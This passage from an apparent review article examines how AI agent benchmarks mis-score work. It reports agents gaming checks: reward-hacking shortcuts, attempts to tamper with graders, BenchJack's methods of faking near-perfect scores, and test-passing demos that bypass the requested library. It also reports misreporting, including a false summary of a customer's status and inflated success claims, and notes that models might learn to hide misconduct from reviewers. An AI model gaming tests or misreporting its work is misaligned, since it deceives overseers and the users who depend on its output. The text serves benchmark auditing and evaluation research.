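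These results suggest that METR's rule would have greatly understated what Opus 4.8 could do on SWE-bench Pro, while the ordinary score overstated it by about 14 points. Reruns could narrow METR's own range, but very long tasks are expensive to repeat, and an agent may find another shortcut when one is blocked. An underestimate is also a serious error for an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities. Publishing the result under each rule, as METR did, at least lets readers see how much the result depends on the rule.

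Jain concludes that newer models exploit these openings much more than older ones. Under the stricter set-up, Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro fell by less than a point, while Opus 4.8's fell by 14.1 points and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell by 20.7. The drops were generally smaller for GPT models and did not grow in the same way. AISI found no clear trend, but this does not contradict Jain's conclusion, because AISI counted attempted shortcuts in cyber tasks across several developers' models, whereas Jain measured how many points the models lost. Jain also notes that attempts became more frequent when the prompt told the agent to keep working without stopping, so differences between evaluations can partly come from the instructions.

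### Recording attempts separately from scores

A failed attempt to cheat leaves the score unchanged, so a benchmark that reports only scores will not reveal it. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks, therefore audited every run for exploit attempts as well as scoring it. Model judges read all 2,912 runs by 14 models, and the researchers checked by hand every finding they counted.

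The researchers found attempts to use forbidden shortcuts in 38 runs (1.3%). Only eight of these runs earned any reward, and the researchers changed those scores to zero. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 percentage points as a result, and the rankings stayed the same. None of the attempts to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the grader runs separately and uses its own clean copy of the checking code.

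Under the researchers' written rule, an attempt counts only if the agent carried out an action and its commands show that it was trying to raise its score without doing the intended work. The agent's reasoning can support a finding but is never required, because much more of the reasoning is visible for some models than for others. An attempt still counts if the agent later reversed it or something blocked it. The researchers record false claims of success separately.

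Cole and colleagues also list 11 borderline cases that they did not count, such as an agent that briefly edited a local build script. Including them all would raise the share of runs with an attempt to at most 1.7%. Ten of the 38 attempts they did count are also debatable. The agent was supposed to write a program that converts unfamiliar drawings into 3D models, but the program returned stored public examples. Excluding these ten lowers the share to 1.0%. The overall rate is low under any of these choices, but the comparison between models is less reliable, because seven of the 11 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon, which has the highest rate at 5.3%, were on one task.

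*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 tasks in repairing live software systems. A run passes the state check if the system recovers under continuing traffic and the repair is safe and lasting. No model judge affects that result. Afterwards, GPT-6 Astra gives each transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more marks an attempt, a broad category that includes looking for solution files. A score of 0.85 or more marks an exploit, which counts as successful only if the run also passes the state check.

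The researchers had three other models judge the same runs. All four judges scored 2,272 of the 3,000 runs.

| Judge | Runs with any flag | Runs marked as exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), measures agreement between two judges, where pₒ is how often they agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Opus 5.5 and Astra put 51.0% of runs in the same category. Given how often each judge used each category, chance would produce about 38.5%, so κ is about 0.20, which is weak agreement. But the two judges ranked the runs similarly by how suspicious they were, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so they disagreed mainly on how suspicious a run had to be before it deserved a flag.

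Fu and colleagues do not claim that any of the judges is more accurate than the others. Most of the missing runs are ones a model refused to judge. Opus 5.5 alone refused 696. If it refused suspicious-looking runs more often than other runs, the comparison leaves out some of the most relevant cases.

The difference between 1.3% in OWE-Bench and 15% to 68% in Incident-Arena is weak evidence of which agents cheat more, because the two benchmarks used different criteria. For OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues counted only actions with a clear purpose and checked them by hand, whereas the Incident-Arena figures include any run that a judge found mildly suspicious.

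### How transcript reviews go wrong

Checking flagged runs by hand catches false alarms but not misses, so reviewers also need to read a sample of unflagged runs, as Thaman did, or test the judge on known cases, as AISI did. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that finding no attempts by a model does not prove it made none. Jain's post does not describe checking the judge's labels by hand, so the 63% figure is less reliable than the drop in score when Cursor closed the shortcuts.

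The transcript can also show that a suspicious result has an innocent explanation. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues built a version of one task in which an outside process restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent reported success in 11 of 17 runs, and all 11 failed the state check. In each of those runs, the tool output showed that the agent had tested the system and seen the test succeed before the fault returned. The reports were overconfident, but the agent was not hiding a fault it had seen persist.

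Reviewers could also find less cheating because models have become better at concealing it. METR regards the overt misconduct of GPT-5.6 Sol as somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR says it could become more worried if a later model showed much less misconduct, since that model might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks outside evaluators cannot settle whether a model is hiding misconduct with tests before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

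## Audits of the checks themselves

Some researchers audit the scoring program instead of the agent. They read its code, run solutions of known quality through it, or ask engineers whether its verdicts are fair. They look for both false passes and false fails.

### Ten benchmarks and an agent that does nothing

In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist based on their ideas of outcome validity and task validity and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and none met every standard for reporting results. Zhu and colleagues then ran experiments to measure how much some of the flaws distorted the scores.

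| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance software jobs) | The agent could reach the benchmark's own tests | An agent could score 100% without resolving any task |
| tau-bench, airline tasks | The right end state was often "no change" | An agent that did nothing scored 38% |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tests varied the numbers in the data but not its shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
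| WebArena (web navigation) | Loose text matching and an unvalidated model judge | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites had changed since the benchmark came out | One leading agent's score 28 points too low |

Most of these flaws raise scores, except in OSWorld, where 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked. Zhu and colleagues also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, during its development. One of the benchmark's checks searched a database's log for a certain command without confirming that the database had executed it, and this flaw alone overstated agents' performance by 32.5%.

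The tau-bench result comes from requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, where the correct outcome is an unchanged database. These requests make up 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that returned only empty responses passed all of them, which was enough to beat the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o on the airline tasks.

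The GPT-4o agent's 35% could in principle have come entirely from requests that needed no action. Running an agent that does nothing takes almost no compute, and publishing its score next to the others would give readers a baseline.

The successor benchmark, tau2-bench, still has this problem. In *Veritas* (November 2026), Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested its checks on 146 airline and banking tasks. For each task, they built attempts known to be right or wrong. The right ones were the reference solution and versions of it with a harmless addition, such as an extra lookup. The wrong ones were an empty run and several near-misses, which skipped one required step or got one value slightly wrong.

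| How the check performed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Judged every attempt correctly | 89 |
| Rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss | 33 |
| Had an unchanged database as its goal | 24 |

In 23 of the 24 tasks where the goal was to leave the database unchanged, the empty run got full marks, because the check did not require the agent to tell the customer anything in particular. In the 33 tasks with accepted near-misses, the check caught 53% of the near-misses on average. It never rejected a solution with a harmless addition, so all the errors in this test were false passes. Zhang and colleagues generated the near-misses mechanically, so the 53% does not measure how often real agents make such mistakes.

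Zhu and colleagues give three rules for checks that compare states. The earlier refund example, in which a customer wants a refund on order 501 and order 502 belongs to someone else, shows what each rule prevents.

1. The goal should include every end state that a successful agent could leave. If the shop's policy allows a refund to either of the customer's two cards, a goal that lists only one card will produce false fails.
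2. The comparison should cover data that ought to stay the same as well as data that ought to change. Otherwise, an agent that refunds order 501 and also cancels order 502 will pass.
3. The goal should be complex enough that a trivial or random change is unlikely to reach it. A goal of "no change" breaks this rule.

A customer-service benchmark cannot easily follow the third rule, because refusing forbidden requests is part of the agent's job. For those requests, the benchmark has to check what the agent tells the customer.

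### Wrong patches that pass weak tests

Zhu and colleagues cite *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench. When an agent's patch had passed the original tests but gave a different result from the reference solution on a new test, two of the researchers examined the test and the patch by hand. One task required a curve-fitting function to handle missing values. The original test removed values from both inputs at once. One agent's patch passed that test but raised an error when only one input had missing values.

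The researchers found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of self-contained bug fixes. In those tasks, 15.7% of the passing patches on Verified and 28.4% on Lite were wrong.

Some false passes came from misread test results rather than weak tests. SWE-bench's harness extracts test results from printed output, and its parser sometimes made mistakes, such as treating a line of description as the name of a test. After Yu and colleagues corrected the parser, 79 passes on Verified and 64 on Lite became failures.

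Together, the new tests and the corrected parser changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of the 44 on Lite. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo lost three, which left both at 53.6%.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more aggressive tool that some of the same researchers built later. A model writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and then writes tests that reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The leading agent dropped to fifth place after its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

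Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out that adding tests to a fixed set of patches can only turn passes into fails. Whether the newly rejected patches are faulty depends on what the new tests require. The model that writes tests for SWE-ABS is given the reference solution, and in 53 of the 500 tasks its tests required details specific to that solution. The researchers corrected those tests before calculating the results above. Excluding the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%.

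Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one task, the agent had to change how a database tool passes on a password. The new test supplies a password that is not text, and 25 previously passing patches fail because they do not convert it to text. *SWE-ABS*'s summary of the issue does not mention such passwords, so any of the 25 patches might be adequate for a project that uses only text passwords.

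*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) also compares agents' patches with the reference solution, but treats a difference in behaviour as a reason to investigate. Wu and colleagues report that generated tests revealed such differences in 260 of 877 passing patches. They inspected 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51, which suggests that the task descriptions often do not fully specify the correct behaviour.

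They also ran all the available developer tests on the 877 patches, not just the ones that SWE-bench normally uses.

| Stronger check | Passing patches on SWE-bench Verified | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All available developer tests | 877 from three agents | 68 (7.8%) |
| UTBoost's tests, on the 26 tasks with weak tests | 584 | 92 (15.7%) |
| UTBoost's tests, on the whole benchmark | 11,041 from 30 agents | 105 (1.0%) |
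| SWE-ABS's tests, on the whole benchmark | The same 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |

The estimates range from 1% to 20% because the added tests differ in strictness and the researchers ran them on different patches. The 15.7% estimate is high partly because it covers only tasks already known to have weak tests. None of these figures measures how many passing patches a project's maintainers would accept, which the next section covers.

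### The direction of the errors in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified came from an audit. In 2024, 93 developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI built the 500-task benchmark from tasks that passed the review.

In February 2026, OpenAI published a second audit that found faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that these tests reject correct solutions, whereas *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes them as tests that incorrect solutions could pass.

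The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| "Narrow" tests that require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
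| "Wide" tests that require features the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task with a narrow test, the test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task description. A correct repair that uses another name fails before any behaviour is tested. In one task with a wide test, the original developers had fixed three problems with a mathematical function at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

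As Wu and colleagues note, OpenAI chose tasks that a model had failed, which are the most likely to have unfair tests. The 59.4% therefore does not apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 of the chosen tasks were faulty, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks have such faults.

Choosing tasks this way also hides false passes. If a test is weak enough to accept wrong patches, o3 would probably have passed it every time, and the task would not have been among the 138. UTBoost has the opposite bias because it can examine a task only if at least one agent has passed it. SWE-bench Verified can therefore contain both the false passes that Yu and colleagues found and the false fails that OpenAI found.

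Faulty tests of the kind OpenAI found would normally lower scores, but a model that has memorized the original repair can still pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

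### SWE-bench Pro and its repair

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, after frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. Two separate reviews then examined these tasks. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which led to 200 tasks being labelled as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and labelled 249 as broken (34.1%).

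Most of the faults fell into four categories.

| Fault | Likely error |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests require implementation details that the prompt does not specify | False fail |
| An underspecified prompt omits requirements that the hidden tests enforce | False fail |
| A misleading prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False fail |
| Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature | False pass |

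The reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. Engineers chose this label most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not selected, so both could have missed faults there.

A model can still pass some broken tasks. A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks. The model with that score must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks, or at least 56 by the agent review's count. Weak tests may have accepted incomplete work, and in other tasks the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

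OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, five months after making it.

Dan and colleagues carried out a larger repair for SWE-Bench Pro V2, repairing 391 of the 731 tasks and removing another 89, or 66% of the benchmark in total. In 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, such as a script that ran a project's whole test suite when only a few tests counted. The 66% figure therefore does not mean that twice as many tasks were broken as OpenAI estimated.

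The team's audits flagged 200 tasks for engineers to examine, and 43 of these stayed unchanged. When a description left out something the tests required, an engineer added it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the revised description. The edit stayed only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

In one task, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The tests expected the name "Sample", while agents following the description returned "Sample.app". No agent had solved the task, but five systems did once the description said to remove ".app".

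The engineers never changed a hidden test to match a description. They removed tasks with faulty tests, including 33 whose tests were insufficient. In one of those, new functions for storing data could do nothing and still pass. In the final set of 642 tasks, the reference solution always passes and an empty patch always fails. Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of these tasks.

Collections of training tasks have similar problems. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to audit 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym. For each suspicious test, a model wrote an alternative patch that followed the task description, then ran the tests to see whether they rejected it. The audit found false fails, in which tests reject a reasonable solution, in 1,091 tasks (48%). Running a patch proves that the tests reject it, but models still had to judge whether the patch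 was reasonable. Both models agreed on 963 of the tasks.

### What the errors do to a score

A benchmark's score combines an agent's true success rate with both kinds of error. Let p be the share of runs that really do the task, with ρ⁻ and ρ⁺ again standing for the false-fail and false-pass rates. The observed score s is

s = p(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − p)ρ⁺.

Suppose an agent completes the task in 600 of 1,000 runs, and the check has a false-fail rate of 10% and a false-pass rate of 15%. The check passes 540 of the 600 successful runs and 60 of the 400 failed ones. The resulting score of 60% matches the true success rate, but one pass in ten is wrong.

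The check failed 60 good runs and passed 60 bad ones, so the score matches the true rate only by coincidence. The same check gives misleading scores to more or less capable agents.

| True success rate | Score | Share of passes that are wrong | Share of fails that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 40% | 3% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% | 15% |
| 90% | 82.5% | 2% | 51% |

The check raises the weakest agent's score and lowers the strongest agent's, which shrinks a true difference of 70 points between them to 52.5. Even a perfect agent can't be expected to score above 90% with this check.

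Audits become more important as agents improve, and the last column shows why. The check's error rates are the same in every row, but better agents produce fewer bad runs, so a larger share of their recorded failures are good runs that the check wrongly rejected. An evaluator who studies only a strong agent's failures will find many faulty verdicts, even if the check rejects only a tenth of good work.

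The last column is also the one to compare with *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an audit of failed runs on five benchmarks. It found that 15.3% of the fail verdicts were wrong, 10.7% because the check rejected good work and 4.7% because the task was broken. The 10.7% is a share of fail verdicts, so we cannot use it for ρ⁻ in the formula unless we know how many runs succeeded. Two model judges found more cases of wrongly rejected work when they could see screenshots of the runs (14 and 10) than when they could not (8 and 6).

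The formula assumes the error rates are the same for every agent. In practice, errors cluster on particular tasks and kinds of wrong answer. On the same tests, Amazon's agent had seven false passes and devlo had three, so correcting both scores with one average rate would have left Amazon's agent in the lead.

### When the agent can change the check

A state check has to read the agent's work to grade it, but the check is unreliable if the agent can also change the tests, the software that runs them or the record of their results. The check can then pass even if the agent hasn't completed the task. Keeping the tests secret does not solve this, because an agent that can change the recorded result doesn't need to know the expected answers.

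In the formula, an agent that never does the task has p = 0, so its score equals ρ⁺, the false-pass rate. Normally that rate depends on how good the tests are. If the agent can control the verdict, it can raise the rate to 1 and get a perfect score.

A program can also influence its own verdict when nobody intends to cheat. Wu and colleagues describe an evaluation of automatic repair programs that predates language-model agents and included bugs in the PHP interpreter. The patched interpreter was part of the system that judged its tests, so a bad patch could have affected the verdict as well as the behaviour under test.

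Wang and colleagues measured how widespread this weakness is. In May 2026 they introduced BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to look for ways to raise a benchmark's score without doing its tasks. They ran it on ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld, and it got near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks.

The researchers then had another coding agent patch the benchmarks and ran BenchJack again. The patches blocked nearly all of the original methods, but BenchJack often found new ones. After one round, the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds, it was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable after their patches.

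Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to benchmark design. Patches held where the benchmark kept the agent well separated from the checking program, scored runs predictably and read results in a structured format. Where the agent and the check shared an environment, patches failed because blocking one route left others open. Isolation may not explain the whole difference, since repeated patching worked on SWE-bench Pro even though they list poor isolation among its main faults.

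BenchJack had instructions to defeat the checks, so these results show only that cheating is possible. The evaluations in the previous section are a better guide to how often models cheat when nobody asks them to. The audit also used an 89-task version of Terminal-Bench, whereas version 3.0 runs the checking program in a separate container.

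## Reviews of work that passed its tests

A project may reject a patch even if it fixes the bug and passes every test. Some researchers therefore review passing runs for problems the tests missed. They have found poor code, violations of procedure, unnecessary edits and, in one experiment, a different product from the one the user had ordered.

### Patches that maintainers would not merge

In March 2026, METR published a study of how maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, judge patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR did not tell them who or what had written a patch. The main analysis used only reviews of patches that had passed the tests and counted all failing patches as rejected.

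Maintainers are not perfectly consistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR treats 68% as the acceptance rate for good work and divides each model's merge rate by it. A model with a merge rate of 34% therefore gets a corrected rate of 50%. The automatic score needs no correction because every human patch passes the tests.

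On average, the merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the automatic score before the correction and 24.2 points below it afterward. These figures imply that the five models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers would merge their work on about 23%, or 33% after the correction. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the passing patches, or 58% on the corrected scale. METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of these patches.

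The correction is exact only if maintainers never accept a bad patch and reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. It also rests on 47 reviews, so the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. That uncertainty alone would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points, and METR's published margins of error don't include it. The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, which had only one reviewer.

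For most rejections, maintainers gave a main reason. Some patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, which stronger tests could in principle catch. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on quality, so the automatic score improved much more than the merge rate did. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

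METR does not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

### Which quality standards a program can check

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe an attempt to turn maintainers' standards into an automatic score. Their employer, Cognition, makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects and specified what would make them accept a patch.

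| Standard | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The patch works and breaks nothing else | Tests |
| The code builds and follows formatting rules | Commands that must finish without an error |
| The agent's own tests are meaningful | Those tests must fail on the original, faulty code |
| The patch changes only what it should | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a model judge |
| The code is readable and follows conventions | A model judge with a written criterion |

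A patch that fails any "blocker" criterion scores zero. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the newer version also gives zero to runs flagged for unfair internet use.

In one task, the agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, so a test of the program's behaviour would pass. But if somebody later changed where the function sends its warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had classed this flaw as a blocker, meaning it must be fixed before the code is merged.

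A program could search for those direct print statements, because the maintainer knew what to look for. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes more general checks, such as whether new code reuses existing functions instead of duplicating them. Better state checks can therefore close part of the quality gap. A reader still has to decide whether a design suits the project, and FrontierCode uses a model judge for that.

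Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks. Cognition reported these results itself, and outsiders cannot easily check the criteria because the company keeps the tasks private.

### Correct results reached by forbidden steps

Tau-bench's designers acknowledged that an agent could skip a required confirmation and still pass. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often passing runs contain problems of this sort. They ran three models four times on each retail and airline task and looked for six kinds of violation, any one of which disqualified a run. An agent could break the company's policy, misstate that policy, misreport data, misdescribe its own actions, ignore the customer's stated wishes, or leave a question unanswered.

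| Model and domain | Success rate | Success rate without violations | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral's model beats Kimi's on the ordinary score and loses to it once violations count.

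In one airline task, a customer whose flight was delayed falsely claims to be a Gold member and demands compensation. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed her membership as "regular". It then transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. The run passed because the agent had looked up the account and left the database unchanged, as the task required. A real colleague who trusted the summary might have paid compensation she was not owed.

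The percentages depend on a model judge, GPT-5, which read each transcript along with the policy and the task's reference answer. It judged its own runs as well as those of the other models. The researchers checked 150 of its findings by hand and confirmed 89%. They also read all 131 airline successes it flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95%. Both checks cover only what the judge flagged, so they do not show how many violations it missed.

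The count also treats all violations alike. Telling a customer that a basic ticket cannot be changed, without mentioning that a cabin upgrade is possible, disqualifies a run just as an invented refund would. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) used different criteria and found an even higher rate. Of 58 tau2-bench runs in which the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored perfectly, 48 (83%) had at least one procedural violation.

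A better state check cannot close most of this gap, because many of these violations leave no trace in the database. A program that reads the action log can catch more of them, for example by confirming that the agent looked up an order before refunding it. *CXBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, SOPBench, that uses programs to check whether each action was allowed and whether the agent completed the procedure. The customer-service tools could also block a refund until the customer has confirmed it. The agent's statements to the customer about the policy are harder to check and need a reader, because a false statement can be phrased in countless ways.

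### Edits to code that was already correct

Bug reports often stay open after somebody has fixed the bug. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice. They took 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, applied the developers' fix in advance and gave agents the original bug report. The right response was to leave the code alone, although agents could add tests or documentation. The five models tested made unnecessary code changes in 35% to 65% of runs.

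The researchers varied the instructions for two of the models. They also made 150 tasks in which the earlier fix was wrong or incomplete, so leaving the code unchanged was a mistake. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent changed no code.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6, bug fixed | GPT-5.4 mini, bug fixed | Sonnet 4.6, bad fix | GPT-5.4 mini, bad fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
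| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% | 81.3% | 93.6% |

Telling agents to reproduce the bug did not help by itself. According to a model judge that read Sonnet's runs, Sonnet found that the bug was gone about equally often under the last two instructions (79.5% and 81.0%). It was much more likely to leave the code alone when the instruction also said that making no change was acceptable. But that instruction also made both models more likely to leave bad fixes in place, and they repaired only 6.0% and 2.9% of them.

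An ordinary SWE-bench check would miss these needless edits as long as the tests still passed. The better state check simply counts any change to the code as a failure. Used alone, it would give a perfect score to an agent that never does anything, like the empty agent that passed many of tau-bench's airline tasks. The tasks with a bad fix prevent this, because an agent that does nothing would leave the bad fix in place and fail.

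Most tasks require some change, so the check has to separate needed edits from unneeded ones. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) did this for 7,660 passing runs by 18 models. They divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring lines, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

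On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in developers' patches by the same method. Agents' patches were more than twice as long, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation.

However, the measure depends on the tests, and a block that isn't needed to pass them may still matter to users. When Goel and colleagues ran extra checks on the unneeded code, 89% of it changed the program's behaviour. They also counted a block as needed if undoing it changed behaviour in the same way as the developers' patch did. By that standard, developers did 4.5 points better than agents, but the standard favours developers because it uses their own patches as the reference.

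Automatically removing unneeded code from an agent's patch risks deleting needed code too. Goel and colleagues deleted every block that could be removed without making the agent's own tests or the project's existing tests fail. This removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the deleted blocks were needed, and 11% of the shortened patches then failed the task's tests. When they instead asked the models to justify each block, about two-thirds of the deletions were right, but the models found only 36% of the unneeded code. A program can flag suspicious edits for a reader, who then has to decide which ones the user would want to keep.

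### A working demo in place of a library

An agent can also pass its tests by building the wrong thing. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework. The instructions called for a reusable library, a set of components that other programmers could put into their own applications. They scored the result with 222 tests that operate the table in a browser. A browser cannot display a library by itself, so the tests ran on a small demo application that was supposed to use the library.

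Each agent did three runs without access to the tests, three in which it could run them and see each test's name and result, and three with that same access and a warning to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The agents never saw the tests' code.

The researchers then checked whether the demo used the library for four functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard.

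| Agent and access to the tests | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs in which the demo bypassed the library or part of it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no access | 165–189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, access with a warning | 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, access without a warning | 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5, no access | 148–173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5, access with a warning | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
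| GPT-5.5, access without a warning | 221–222 | 3 of 3 |

(The run that passed 161 tests had access but never ran them.)

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. With the tests, they passed nearly everything, but in seven of the twelve runs at least one function existed only in the demo or was duplicated there. The researchers confirmed this by replacing parts of the library with code that does nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed because the demo had its own resizing code. In a Claude run whose demo used the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

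This differs from special-casing because the demo's table worked, but a programmer who wanted to reuse the table would have found the library unused or missing. One GPT-5.5 run passed 221 tests with a single 1,758-line file and no library, yet its final report listed "standalone table primitives" among the things it had built.

The experiment covers one task, two agents and one harness, so it cannot show how common the problem is, a question Ma and colleagues leave open.

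A better state check could solve this problem. The evaluator could supply the demo, so that only the library's code can make the tests pass. The researchers did this for the six runs without access to the tests, but they had to write a separate adapter for each library because every agent had organised its code differently. A task that prescribed the code's structure would avoid this work, at the risk of making the tests too strict. The evaluator could also replace the library with empty code. Both options require someone to first read the delivered work and notice that the tests are measuring the wrong part of it.

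### Reviewers disagree and cost more

Defenders of automatic tests can argue that reviewers are not fully reliable. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged, whereas a test normally returns the same result each time.

METR's corrected rate implies that about 58 of every 100 passing AI patches are acceptable. If maintainers reject 32% of those, they turn down about 19 acceptable patches along with the 42 unacceptable ones, so roughly three in ten rejections are mistaken. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence about a particular patch. The average gap is more reliable because the correction already accounts for this kind of error.

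Much of the disagreement also seems to concern finishing touches. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to merge-ready. When METR applied that lower threshold to the AI patches, they still scored roughly half as high as they did on the tests.

The stronger objection is the amount of labor required. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for the full set. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that the written criteria are subjective, because a maintainer decides which ones are blockers and how much weight to give the others. But an evaluator can reuse the criteria for any number of new models. METR's maintainers would have to review new patches for each model, although a sample of passing runs is enough to estimate the gap.
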